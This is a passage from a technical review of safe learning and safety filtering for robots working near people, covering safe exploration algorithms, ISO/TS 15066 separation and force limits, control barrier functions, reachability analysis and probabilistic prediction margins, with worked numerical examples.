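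Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy *δ-safe* if a robot following it could get home with a probability of at least δ when recalled at an unpredictable moment. The robot chooses the most informative policy that meets this condition. The definition formalizes a habit of beginners with model helicopters, who lift the helicopter just off the ground and put it down again, staying low enough that it would land safely if the motor stopped.

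When the robot is unsure how its surroundings work, the planner has to apply the definition to each possibility separately, checking whether the robot could get back in each case. Suppose a rover has to return through a gate that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. If the planner averages the two possibilities, it models a gate that opens half the time and concludes that the rover will eventually get through if it keeps trying. In reality, the rover has a 50% chance of being stuck for good.

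The rover also needs a single return plan that works without further information. If the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other, the rover can be certain that a route exists without knowing which way to turn. A robot arm would have the same problem if one way of withdrawing were safe only beside an attentive worker and another only beside a distracted one.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so every known exact method can become extremely slow as the problem grows. Their practical method uses the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the possible models disagree, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of getting home. It first finds the best return plan, then the most informative outward plan that keeps this bound above δ. The method is cautious, and in one small example it overestimated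 the chance of failure by a factor of two.

They tested it on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height measurements. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave.

| Required probability of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
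| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater and stopped collecting data. Among the rovers with a requirement, those with a looser one learned much more. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet. Planning took about 5.9 seconds per step at the 98% level, compared with 1.6 seconds for unsafe exploration.

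A robot that can always return to safety may still do damage before it gets back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the return requirement with a separate limit on how dangerous each step could be, again using a simulated Mars rover. The method explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. A rover without the return requirement quickly reached a spot with no safe path onwards, and one that checked only for a way back behaved unsafely because its model treated every place as reachable.

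### Expanding from a safe region

A different approach starts from a few settings that are safe and tests new ones close to them. It suits problems in which the robot tunes a handful of numbers, such as a speed or a stiffness, and can measure how safe each trial was. The best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt, dates from 2015. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built a successor called StageOpt that certifies settings by the same rule:

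lower bound on the margin at x − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

Here x is a setting already certified as safe, x′ is a new one, h is the lowest acceptable safety margin, and L is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance.

Suppose an engineer wants to know how fast a robot arm can safely move near a worker. The margin is the closest the arm comes to the worker's hand, minus the minimum allowed distance, and it must stay above zero. At 0.2 m/s, the engineer measures a margin of 0.5 m and knows that it can fall by at most 2 m for each extra metre per second. The arm would have to move at least 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25 m/s faster for the margin to reach zero, so this one measurement shows that every speed below 0.45 m/s is safe.

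The arm can now try a faster speed. If its margin is 0.3 m at 0.4 m/s, the certified range extends to 0.55 m/s. Measurement error shrinks this range. If the first measurement could have been off by 0.1 m, the engineer must assume a margin of only 0.4 m, which certifies speeds up to 0.4 m/s. The certificate is also wrong if L is wrong. If the true rate is 4 instead of 2, the margin at 0.45 m/s could be −0.5 m.

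The algorithm gets its lower bounds from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown curve. For each setting, tried or not, the model gives a best guess and an error band, which is narrow near measured settings and wide elsewhere. The algorithm then tries the setting with the widest band among the certified settings where a good result could certify new ones. StageOpt first expands the certified region and then looks for the best-performing setting inside it, whereas SafeOpt alternates between the two.

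Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, every trial satisfies the constraint. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost. But the certified region can't jump across a gap, so the algorithm will never find the best setting if it lies beyond a band of dangerous ones.

Certifying a large region also takes many trials. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents a method that reduces the number of trials by checking the safety of a setting only when the task requires it. The method can be added to learning algorithms that ignore safety.

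#### Trials on patients

Doctors have used these methods on people with spinal cord injuries, whose muscles can respond to electrical pulses from electrodes near the spinal cord. The best pattern of pulses differs between patients, and a bad one can hurt the patient or hold back rehabilitation. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to choose patterns for a tetraplegic patient practising gripping, in 564 trials over ten weeks. They required every pattern to stay above a safety threshold, and none of the patterns tried was unsafe. After about 400 trials, the algorithm's choices were better than the physicians' best.

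*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes more risk to handle more variables. SafeOpt-style methods can struggle to expand the safe region when there are more than about ten variables. On an artificial problem with 1,000 variables, SafeOpt never got beyond its starting points. The new method can accept a setting when the *upper* end of its error band is above the threshold, meaning that the setting might be safe. This is mathematically justified only if the required probability of safety is below one half. For stricter requirements, the method requires the lower end to be above the threshold.

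The researchers used the method to improve control of a paraplegic patient's leg muscles, starting from 132 configurations based on clinical knowledge and running 504 more trials over a month. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three of the recommended configurations were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but they caused no injury or pain.

Three unsafe choices in 504 is far better than the mathematics guarantees. Clinical knowledge had already limited the search, and Wei and colleagues warn that the method may make more unsafe choices on a problem without such limits. Each study involved one patient and constrained the effects of stimulation on that patient's body. Neither required predicting how someone would react to a moving machine.

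### Learning how the surroundings respond

A robot that has to choose a new movement every fraction of a second needs more than a few tuned parameters. Model-based reinforcement learning gives it a model that predicts the result of each action, and an estimate of how far off each prediction could be.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) starts from a simple policy with a small *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the policy reliably brings the system back to its target. The robot tries informative actions that keep it inside this region. The measurements improve its model, so it can prove that a larger region is safe. To check the region, the method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and must fall at every step on the way back to the target. According to As and colleagues, the method needs a simulator to draw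 samples from, so a robot can't use it for ordinary learning on the job.

ActSafe keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data so far. It is pessimistic about danger, and permits a policy only if the expected cost stays within d under every model in the set. It is optimistic about learning, and picks the permitted policy that could take the robot through the states where its predictions are least certain. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises the reward under the same pessimistic cost limit.

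At the bin, the limit might be an expected 0.02 violations per episode. Suppose the plausible models predict between 0 and 0.01 for edging forward and between 0 and 0.3 for a full reach. The full reach may be harmless, but ActSafe forbids it for now because the upper estimate exceeds the limit. It chooses edging forward over staying parked because the outcome of edging forward is less certain. If the reactions to edging forward then rule out the models that predict the most violations, and the range for a full reach shrinks to 0 to 0.015, the robot is allowed to reach in.

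A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof requires a starting set of safe policies, smooth dynamics, noise that is independent between steps, and *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning that the true behaviour lies within the model's error bands as often as it should.

#### Did violations during training reach zero?

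In its simplest tests, ActSafe (As et al.) used Gaussian processes to learn two classic simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. It received no penalties for unsafe behavior over ten episodes of exploration. The same algorithm without pessimism did receive penalties, so the caution was necessary, but ActSafe ended with a lower reward than that version.

Gaussian processes become too slow for camera images, so the researchers used neural networks for a set of simulated navigation tasks. A network that starts with random weights can't tell what is safe, so they let the robot collect data for 200,000 steps before requiring it to behave safely. After that, ActSafe broke the safety limit far less than the other methods. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, but it came when the robot had learned least. It represents a period of controlled or supervised operation,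 according to As and colleagues.

Goodall and Belardinelli instead gave the robot a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Before each action, their safety filter uses Gaussian processes to predict what would happen if the robot took the action and then switched to the backup. If the prediction's error bands avoid unsafe states and end up inside the region, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the backup takes over.

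This method had some violations early in training, while the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated, but none in any of the ten tasks by the end. On the most complex task, a one-legged hopping robot, the filter overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright and counted as perfectly safe, but the backup controller was controlling it the whole time. The formal guarantee for that task was weaker than the result, because a tolerated risk of one in 10,000 per step adds up to 10% over an episode of 1,000 steps.

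In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), the robot has no backup controller and learns its own safety filter. It trains the filter inside its learned model to avoid failures and states where the model is uncertain. As the robot gathers data, the model is uncertain about fewer states, and the filter allows more actions. Compared with established methods, this reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold on a pole balanced on a cart and on a simulated walking robot.

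| Method | Violations while learning | What the robot needed first |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe with Gaussian processes | None | Safe starting policies |
| ActSafe with neural networks | Far fewer than with other methods | 200,000 steps without a safety requirement |
| Recovery-based shielding | Some early on, none at the end | A backup controller and a region it can hold |
| Dyna-SAuR (Eisele and colleagues) | At most one per run on the cart task | A set of initial data |

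All of these results come from simulations, and the robots that did best either faced a small problem or began with a lot of knowledge. For a robot near people, the early safety violations matter most. Cutting failures a hundredfold is excellent progress for a walking robot that can be picked up after a fall, but near people even one remaining failure could injure someone.

### How people break the assumptions

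These methods share several assumptions about what the robot is learning. Some hold for a person working beside the robot, and engineers can work around a few of the others.

**A safe starting point** is the easiest to provide. The arm has to start close enough for the worker to react, so it can't just be parked, and it has to move so slowly and gently that no reaction could lead to an injury. This is possible for a light arm with a soft gripper, but may not be for an arm that carries a blade.

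**Many repetitions** are harder to get. The two patients each went through more than 500 trials, with medical staff watching, and the results applied only to them. An arm that reached into the bin once a minute during eight-hour shifts would need 417 shifts to make 200,000 reaches. The comparison is rough because a simulator step is much shorter than a reach, but the worker would probably leave the job before the arm had made that many. Engineers can reduce the number of repetitions needed by tuning fewer settings or by pooling data from many workers, but pooled data describe workers in general and may not fit an unusual one.

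**A fixed response** is an assumption that people clearly violate, because workers get tired and get used to the arm. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they treated their patient's response to stimulation as unchanging, even though the therapy was meant to improve it. In StageOpt, a certified setting stays certified, because new data can only narrow the error bands. If a worker stops paying attention to the arm after a month, StageOpt still allows the speeds it certified in the first week.

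The fix is to rely less on measurements as they age. In the speed example, suppose the margin could shrink by up to 0.05 m per week as the worker gets used to the arm. After four weeks without a new measurement, the engineer can count on a margin of only 0.3 m at 0.2 m/s, and the certified speed limit drops from 0.45 to 0.35 m/s. This works for gradual change if somebody knows the rate, but not for sudden changes, such as a worker looking away for two seconds.

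Lapses of attention also cause a statistical problem. The proofs assume that the noise in each measurement is independent, but a worker who is distracted during one reach is likely to be distracted during the next. If the robot treats ten reaches from the same attentive spell as independent, its error band becomes about three times narrower than after one reach, which is too narrow because all ten reflect the same state of attention. Spreading the measurements over different days would help.

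The assumption of **a smooth response** fails when people make sudden decisions. Suppose the margin falls by only 1 m for each extra metre per second, half the rate the engineer allowed for. But at 0.35 m/s the arm begins to startle the worker, who jerks a hand 0.4 m towards it. At 0.45 m/s, a speed certified as safe based on the first measurement, the hand is then 15 cm inside the minimum distance. The *probability* that a worker flinches may well rise smoothly with speed, and the robot could learn that curve over many reaches, but a guarantee based on it would again be about an average.

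Physical contact also often invalidates a single smooth safety proof, because the equations of motion switch abruptly when a robot goes from moving freely to touching, sticking or sliding (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*). The paper's examples of contact-rich tasks include massaging a person. Engineers can use a separate proof for each kind of contact, and controllers that yield when they meet resistance.

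**The robot's arm can nearly always withdraw**, but withdrawing doesn't undo an injury to a person. The arm's retreat is also less certain than the Mars rover's drive home, because a worker can lean into the space the arm needs, whereas the ground on Mars stayed still.

The most reliable backup is therefore one that doesn't need the worker to cooperate. An arm bolted to a bench can stop if it is moving slowly enough to do so in time, but a humanoid robot that stops mid-step may fall on the worker.

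## How can a robot protect a person whatever the person does?

Whether an arm can stop in time depends on its speed, the person's distance and how quickly the person could close the gap, not on what the person is likely to do. Engineers can therefore build a safety filter with a *worst-case guarantee*, which holds for every human movement within stated physical limits, such as a top speed. The guarantee holds even if the robot's human model is completely wrong or missing, and the robot may still try any action the filter allows.

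### Two methods from the factory floor

Factories already use two methods of this kind. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people while moving, but only gently enough not to hurt them. Both appear in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO (2025) has since moved most of it into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations. The separation distance is in a binding annex and the contact limits are in an advisory one.

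The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including what the robot carries. A hot metal bolt, for example, can do more harm than a much larger box of tissues.

#### Keeping far enough away

The *protective separation distance* is the shortest distance that the rules permit between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot, according to the definition that *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes from ISO/TS 15066. The formula adds up everything that could shrink the gap before the robot is at a standstill:

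S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Take a robot that moves at 1 m/s, needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes to a halt in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h (T_r + T_s) | How far the person can come while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
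| S_s | The robot's braking distance | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.09 m |

The person accounts for more than half of the total. A robot that doesn't measure how fast people are moving has to assume a walking pace of 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Marvel and Norcross discuss how to choose the other inputs in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

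These inputs are easy to get wrong. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a common factory arm, moving at 5 m/s, before adding most of the sensor allowances. It assumes that the arm reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 cm. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, which would raise the result to about 0.44 m. By contrast, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 m for a smaller arm that moves at only 0.5 m/s and relies on cameras.

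An engineer can also turn the formula round, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does, to find the highest safe speed at the current distance. For the robot in the table, with the same brakes, the results are:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 1.50 m | 1.43 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.65 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
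| 0.36 m or less | 0 |

The last row is a problem at the parts bin, because under this method the arm can never reach into a bin while the worker's hand is in it. Even if the arm moved forward very slowly and could brake instantly, a hand could travel 16 cm during the reaction time, and the sensor allowances add another 20 cm.

#### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows that reach if the arm is slow enough. To turn a limit on force into a limit on speed, ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the limit step by step. The mass m_R is the part of the robot's inertia that acts at the point of contact, m_H is the corresponding mass of the body part, and the spring, with stiffness k, stands for soft tissue. After the robot hits, the spring compresses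 until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the spring holds the energy

½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

and v is the speed of the impact. A spring under a force F holds F² / 2k. If F_max is the largest force the body part can tolerate, the highest safe speed is therefore

v_max = F_max / √(k μ)

For example, with a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, a hand of 1 kg and an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg, the arm may hit the hand at up to 0.63 m/s if the hand can recoil. If the arm traps the hand against the side of the bin, the hand behaves like an infinitely heavy object, μ rises to the full 3 kg and the limit falls to 0.32 m/s. With an arm of 30 kg, the limit is 0.56 m/s for a free hand and only 0.10 m/s for a trapped one, so a heavy arm is much more dangerous mainly when the hand is trapped.

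In this formula, v is the *relative* speed, so a worker who swings a hand into a parked arm at 1.6 m/s exceeds all four limits. Zanella and colleagues also ask what a robot can do to stay "safe" if someone runs into it while it is standing still. A robot can at most guarantee a limit on the harm that its own motion adds.

The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. Because tissue tolerates brief loads better, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the force for impacts shorter than half a second, which at least doubles the permitted speed.

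*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to distrust the simplest versions of these rules. ISO's basic method takes half the robot's total mass as the mass in the collision, which is wrong because the effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. A separate rule treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe for blunt robots, but a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed. For sharp or edged parts that trap a person, experiments have shown that ISO's limits are too high to prevent skin damage. Stopping the robot when it feels contact also doesn't help much, because the force peaks before the robot can react, so the robot has to slow down before it hits someone.

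### What a safety filter computes

Both industrial methods work by capping the robot's speed. A more general safety filter checks whether the whole state, meaning the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, is in a *safe set*. This set contains the states from which the robot can keep satisfying the safety constraint from then on. For example, an arm that moves at 0.9 m/s towards a person 0.8 m away is outside the safe set in the table above. The arm hasn't touched the person, but it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time.

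Like Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, which is built around a backup controller, the filter needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking, that works from anywhere in the safe set. If an action would take the robot out of the set, the filter either starts the fallback or makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the robot inside. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to construct such filters, and two of them are especially common in work on robots near people.

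#### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a formula h that measures how far a state is from the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer picks. When h is large, the robot may use up its margin quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not use up any more, so h never becomes negative. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the robot proposed. It can usually find this action within a few milliseconds, so it can repeat the calculation in every control cycle.

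Suppose the worker's hand is still, h is the robot's distance from the hand minus the minimum allowed distance of 0.2 m, and α is 2 per second. When the hand is 0.45 m away, h is 0.25 m, so the gap may shrink at no more than αh = 0.5 m/s. If the robot's planned motion is towards the hand at 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces that speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

If the hand may move at up to 1.6 m/s, the gap could shrink at that speed even with the arm still, so at 0.45 m the arm would have to back away at 1.1 m/s. At the minimum distance it would have to retreat as fast as the hand could advance. An arm bolted to a bench soon runs out of room to retreat, so this h is not a valid barrier function. A barrier function is valid only if, in every state in the safe set, the robot has at least one action that it can physically perform and that meets the condition whatever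 the person does. No bolted-down robot can guarantee a minimum distance from someone determined to touch it. The factory rule is achievable because it requires only that the arm has stopped by the time anyone arrives.

The method doesn't include a way to find a valid h. A real arm also can't change its speed instantly, so h has to account for braking distance as well as position. Limits on contact force are even harder to handle, partly because, as Zhang and colleagues note, they also depend on quantities such as acceleration.

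#### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it. The method treats the encounter as a game. One player controls the robot and tries to keep the safety margin large. The other controls the person and makes whatever movement would shrink the margin the most. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both play perfectly from state x. In steps of time, it satisfies

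V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(x′) }

Here ℓ(x) is the current margin, u is the robot's action, d is the person's movement and x′ is the state one step later. The person's movement is the inner choice, so the imaginary opponent sees the robot's action before choosing. A computer sets V equal to ℓ everywhere, then applies the rule repeatedly until the values settle. The robot is safe exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. In continuous time the rule becomes a differential equation, which gives the method its name.

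In the simplest version of the game, the arm moves along a line and can only brake. The opponent's best move is to head straight toward the arm at top speed. With the figures from the first table, the person covers 0.48 m while the arm brakes to a stop over 0.15 m, so the safe set begins at a separation of 0.63 m. This is the separation formula without the reaction time and sensor allowances. For an arm that can also swerve or withdraw, the calculation finds the best escape from each state.

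A filter based on V can let the robot act freely until V is almost zero and then take the action that keeps V highest. No filter with the same guarantee can permit more. Calculating V, however, can take a lot of computation. If a computer divides each variable into 100 values, a gripper and a hand on a tabletop, described by four variables in total, have 100 million states. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, which makes 10²⁴ states even without the person. Johansson and colleagues describe the exact calculation as intractable for systems with many variables and report that researchers have used reinforcement learning to approximate V. But if the approximation is too high for some state, the filter may permit an action from which the robot can't recover.

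Assuming a perfect opponent also makes the filter very cautious, because it must guard at every moment against movements that workers hardly ever make, such as lunging at the robot arm. A robot could use learned predictions to rule out unlikely movements and so move more freely, but its safety would then depend on those predictions.

### Training behind the filter

#### Always having a way to stop

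A robot arm doesn't need the full safe set if it can check one plan at a time. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a filter that does this for an arm that learns by trial and error. The learning program picks a new target position five times a second, and the filter runs 250 times a second. In each cycle, the filter takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended movement, adds a full emergency stop to the end, and checks whether any part of the arm could touch any part of a person before the arm has stopped.

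For this check, the filter encloses the arm and the person in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. The arm's capsules cover everywhere it will pass through before it stops. The person's capsules cover everywhere the person could reach in that time if no joint moves faster than 2 m/s. If the arm's capsules don't overlap the person's, the arm carries out the next 4 milliseconds of its planned motion. Otherwise, it makes the emergency stop checked in the previous cycle.

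The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and takes a step only if it already has a verified stop to follow. So a safe stop is available at every moment, no matter how long the robot runs or how badly the learning program behaves. Each check took about half a millisecond on a laptop.

With the joint limits that Thumm and Althoff used, the arm takes a little over 0.2 seconds to stop from full speed. A hand moving at 2 m/s could travel about 45 cm in that time. The arm can come closer to the person than this if it slows down first.

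They trained the robot in simulation, where it made up to 6,000 attempts to reach a target. Beside it, the simulation played a recording of a real person walking up to the table and working there with a wrench. They shifted the person's position by up to 20 cm and the starting time by up to a second, so that the robot couldn't memorise the recording. Without the filter, the arm hit the person dangerously in about 20% of attempts. With the filter, there were no dangerous collisions, even at the start of training, when the robot was moving at random.

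Both robots reached about 65% of their targets by the end. The robot with the filter ran out of time in around 25% of attempts, mostly because the person was in the way. In the remaining 10%, the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff count these collisions as safe, which is reasonable if a wrist brushes the arm but less so if a face hits it.

In a second test, the person was directly between the arm and its target. The robot without the filter collided in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter during the second half, and it never learned to reach the target. The robot with the filter learned to go around the person. Since a collision ended the attempt, the filter gave the robot more time to discover the detour. So the filter can help the robot learn its task, although in the first test the robot without it learned slightly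 faster.

These tests show that the arm can explore at random beside a moving person without its own motion putting the person at risk, as long as the sensors and brakes work as assumed. They do not measure how well the robot would learn people's reactions, because the recording could not change in response to the robot.

#### Allowing contact

Thumm and colleagues later extended the filter to robots that may touch people. The new version, SARA shield, still predicts everywhere the arm and the person could be. When contact is possible, it checks whether the arm could trap the person, then slows the arm until its energy is below the injury limit for that kind of contact and that part of the body. Experiments have found that a person who is free to move can safely withstand up to 20 times the contact force of one who is trapped, so a filter that can't distinguish the two cases always has to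 treat the person as trapped. SARA shield was significantly faster than earlier methods, and the arm's energy at contact stayed below the injury thresholds. It limits only the initial blow, so engineers have to add another mechanism to release someone the arm keeps pressing against.

Some tasks involve contact with a person. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small arm to pick objects such as screws out of a person's open palm. In simulation, where a flat half-kilogram plate stood in for the hand, a robot rewarded only for reaching the object pressed harder than the 50-newton comfort limit in 52% of attempts. Adding a reward for gentle contact cut this to 13%, and also rewarding smooth movement and smaller steps near the hand cut it to 0.2%. The robot succeeded in about 87% of attempts, against 33% for constrained policy optimisation and 56% for another standard method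 that penalises violations.

A violation rate of 0.2% is very low for a learned policy, but it would still mean a painful squeeze every 500 handovers. Before they let the robot near people, Mulkana and colleagues therefore added a control barrier function for energy:

h = 0.30 J − ½ m v²

The effective mass m is 0.93 kg, so the filter slows any movement faster than 0.8 m/s to that speed without changing its direction. The filter works without retraining or information about what the robot has learned.

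Twelve people then took part in 360 handovers with the real arm. All the measured forces were below 10 newtons, and 95% were below 7. The participants were told to be careful, and some moved their hands to help the gripper. The filter also makes the arm less accurate because it restrains small corrections near the target, which was one reason why half of 30 test reaches missed by more than a centimetre.

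The measured forces are better evidence of safety than the filter's stated guarantee. Mulkana and colleagues chose the energy limit by experiment and argue that it keeps the force under 50 newtons. But by the spring formula, the force also depends on how stiff the hand is. If the hand in the earlier illustration were trapped and absorbed the full 0.30 joules, the force on it would reach about 210 newtons. Guaranteeing 50 newtons at that stiffness would require an energy limit of about 0.017 joules, which this arm reaches at 0.19 m/s.

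One robot trained beside a recording and the other trained without the filter, against a plate, so neither learned by trial and error on living people. Both results support using a filter near people more strongly than learning near them.

### The price of not trusting anyone

Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot can trivially satisfy the safety standards by staying switched off. In tight spaces, a worst-case filter often keeps the robot almost as still. At the bin, separation monitoring alone stops the arm whenever the worker's hand is within 36 cm, so the arm never moves if the worker picks parts continuously.

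Engineers can combine the two industrial methods, using separation monitoring at a distance and force limits close up. With the figures above, the 3 kg arm would slow down as the worker approached, reach 0.32 m/s at a distance of about 56 cm and then keep that speed. At that speed, a half-metre reach would take about 1.6 seconds, compared with half a second at 1 m/s. The same reach would take the 30 kg arm five seconds. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes how many factories instead choose one constant speed that would be safe in the worst possible collision at that workplace. Every cycle then takes longer, even when nobody is near.

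These speed limits also restrict what the robot can learn about people. A worker who ignores an arm moving at 0.32 m/s might well flinch from one moving at 1 m/s.

Better hardware lets a robot work faster and closer to a person without weakening the guarantee. If the arm in the first table reacted in 0.02 seconds instead of 0.1, and better sensors cut the allowances from 20 cm to 5 cm, the distance at which it must stand still would fall from 36 cm to about 8 cm. A lighter arm can move faster under the force limits. Thumm and colleagues report that robots with formally verified separation monitoring can keep working with a person only about 20 cm away, as long as the system continuously measures the person's position.

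### How the guarantee can fail

"Whatever the person does" always means whatever they do within assumed limits, the most obvious of which is a limit on their speed. Thumm and Althoff took 2 m/s from the same family of safety standards that gives 1.6 m/s for walking, and the later filter uses 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 3 m/s would need a separation of 1.65 m from the robot in the first table, instead of 1.09 m. Someone who trips could also put a hand out faster than either limit. A higher limit covers more of these cases but makes the robot stop more often.

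**Sensing** is a bigger weakness, because a filter can't protect a person it hasn't detected. Thumm and colleagues assume that the system can measure the position of the whole body with a known maximum error and delay. A motion-tracking system did this in their laboratory, but in a factory, a pallet may hide the worker's arm from the camera, or a second worker may step out from behind the first. The cameras may also lag more than the engineer assumed, and an extra 0.2 seconds increases the required distance in the first table by 0.52 m, or nearly half.

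The filter may also contain a learned part, even though it uses no learned human model. The safety framework in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* locates people with neural networks and sets the robot's speed accordingly. If a network missed a worker in unfamiliar clothing, the arm would run at full speed, and the filter's mathematics would not protect the worker. A light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when anything crosses it, is cruder but doesn't have to recognise a person.

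The robot can also break the assumptions. Worn brakes or a heavier load lengthen the stopping distance, and a gripper holding a screwdriver is no longer blunt. Walking robots have a more basic problem. The proof of verified stopping assumes that a robot at rest is safe, which is true of an arm on a bench, but a humanoid may fall when it stops. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, describes research on controllers that can cope with falls and hardware failures.

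Until those controllers are reliable, a humanoid needs a fallback like the safety mode of Tau's cleaning robots, which lie down on the floor. If lying down takes two seconds, a person can walk 3.2 m in that time, more than the width of many kitchens.

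## Can the robot rely on what it has learned about a person when it decides what is safe?

A robot can work much closer to people if its safety filter guards only against movements that are plausible under its model of them, rather than against the worst case.

The arm moving at 1 m/s had to keep 1.09 m away from a person. Of that distance, 0.64 m covered how far the person could approach in the 0.4 seconds the arm needs to react and stop. If the robot can predict the position of the person's hand 0.4 seconds ahead to within 10 cm, the filter can replace the 0.64 m with 0.10 m. The arm then needs to stay only 0.55 m from the hand's predicted position.

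An engineer can give at best a *probabilistic guarantee* that a worker's hand will stay close to where the robot predicts, because no law of physics keeps it there. Such a guarantee holds with a stated probability if a statistical assumption is true. For example, the hand might stay within 10 cm of the prediction 99% of the time, provided the worker keeps behaving as in the data used to calculate that figure. The engineer can plan for the remaining 1%, perhaps by padding the gripper. If the assumption is false, nobody knows how often the hand will be more than 10 cm from the prediction.

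### Margins that grow with uncertainty

The simplest way to use a human model safely is to add a margin for its errors. An early filter called the safe set algorithm did not account for how a robot's uncertainty about a person changes during an encounter. Liu and Tomizuka (2015), in *Safe exploration*, replaced it with the safe exploration algorithm, which estimates during the encounter how far off its predictions tend to be and sets the margin to match. In simulations comparing the two filters, the robot using the new one became less uncertain about the person as they interacted, as people do with each other.

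The margin is three standard deviations of the prediction error:

margin = 3 √(gᵀ Σ g)

The matrix Σ describes how large the errors usually are in each direction, and g describes how much movement in each direction affects safety. Errors along the line between hand and gripper count fully toward the safety margin, while sideways errors add almost nothing. If the standard deviation along that line is 12 cm when the robot first meets the worker, the margin is 36 cm. If the standard deviation falls to 4 cm after a few hundred reaches, the margin shrinks to 12 cm.

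When errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 99.7% of them are within three standard deviations. Pandya and Liu use this margin and take their 99.7% figure from this rule, so the figure depends on the robot's estimate of its errors. If the true standard deviation is 6 cm but the robot estimates 4 cm, the 12 cm margin covers only two standard deviations, and the hand is outside it 4.6% of the time instead of 0.3%.

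A robot can easily make this mistake if it measures its errors only while it is far from people. The simulated robot that kept away from people had small errors, so a filter that used them would give it a small margin when it first came close to someone.

The errors also may not follow a bell curve. For an arbitrary distribution, up to one error in nine can be more than three standard deviations from the average, even if the robot has estimated the standard deviation perfectly.

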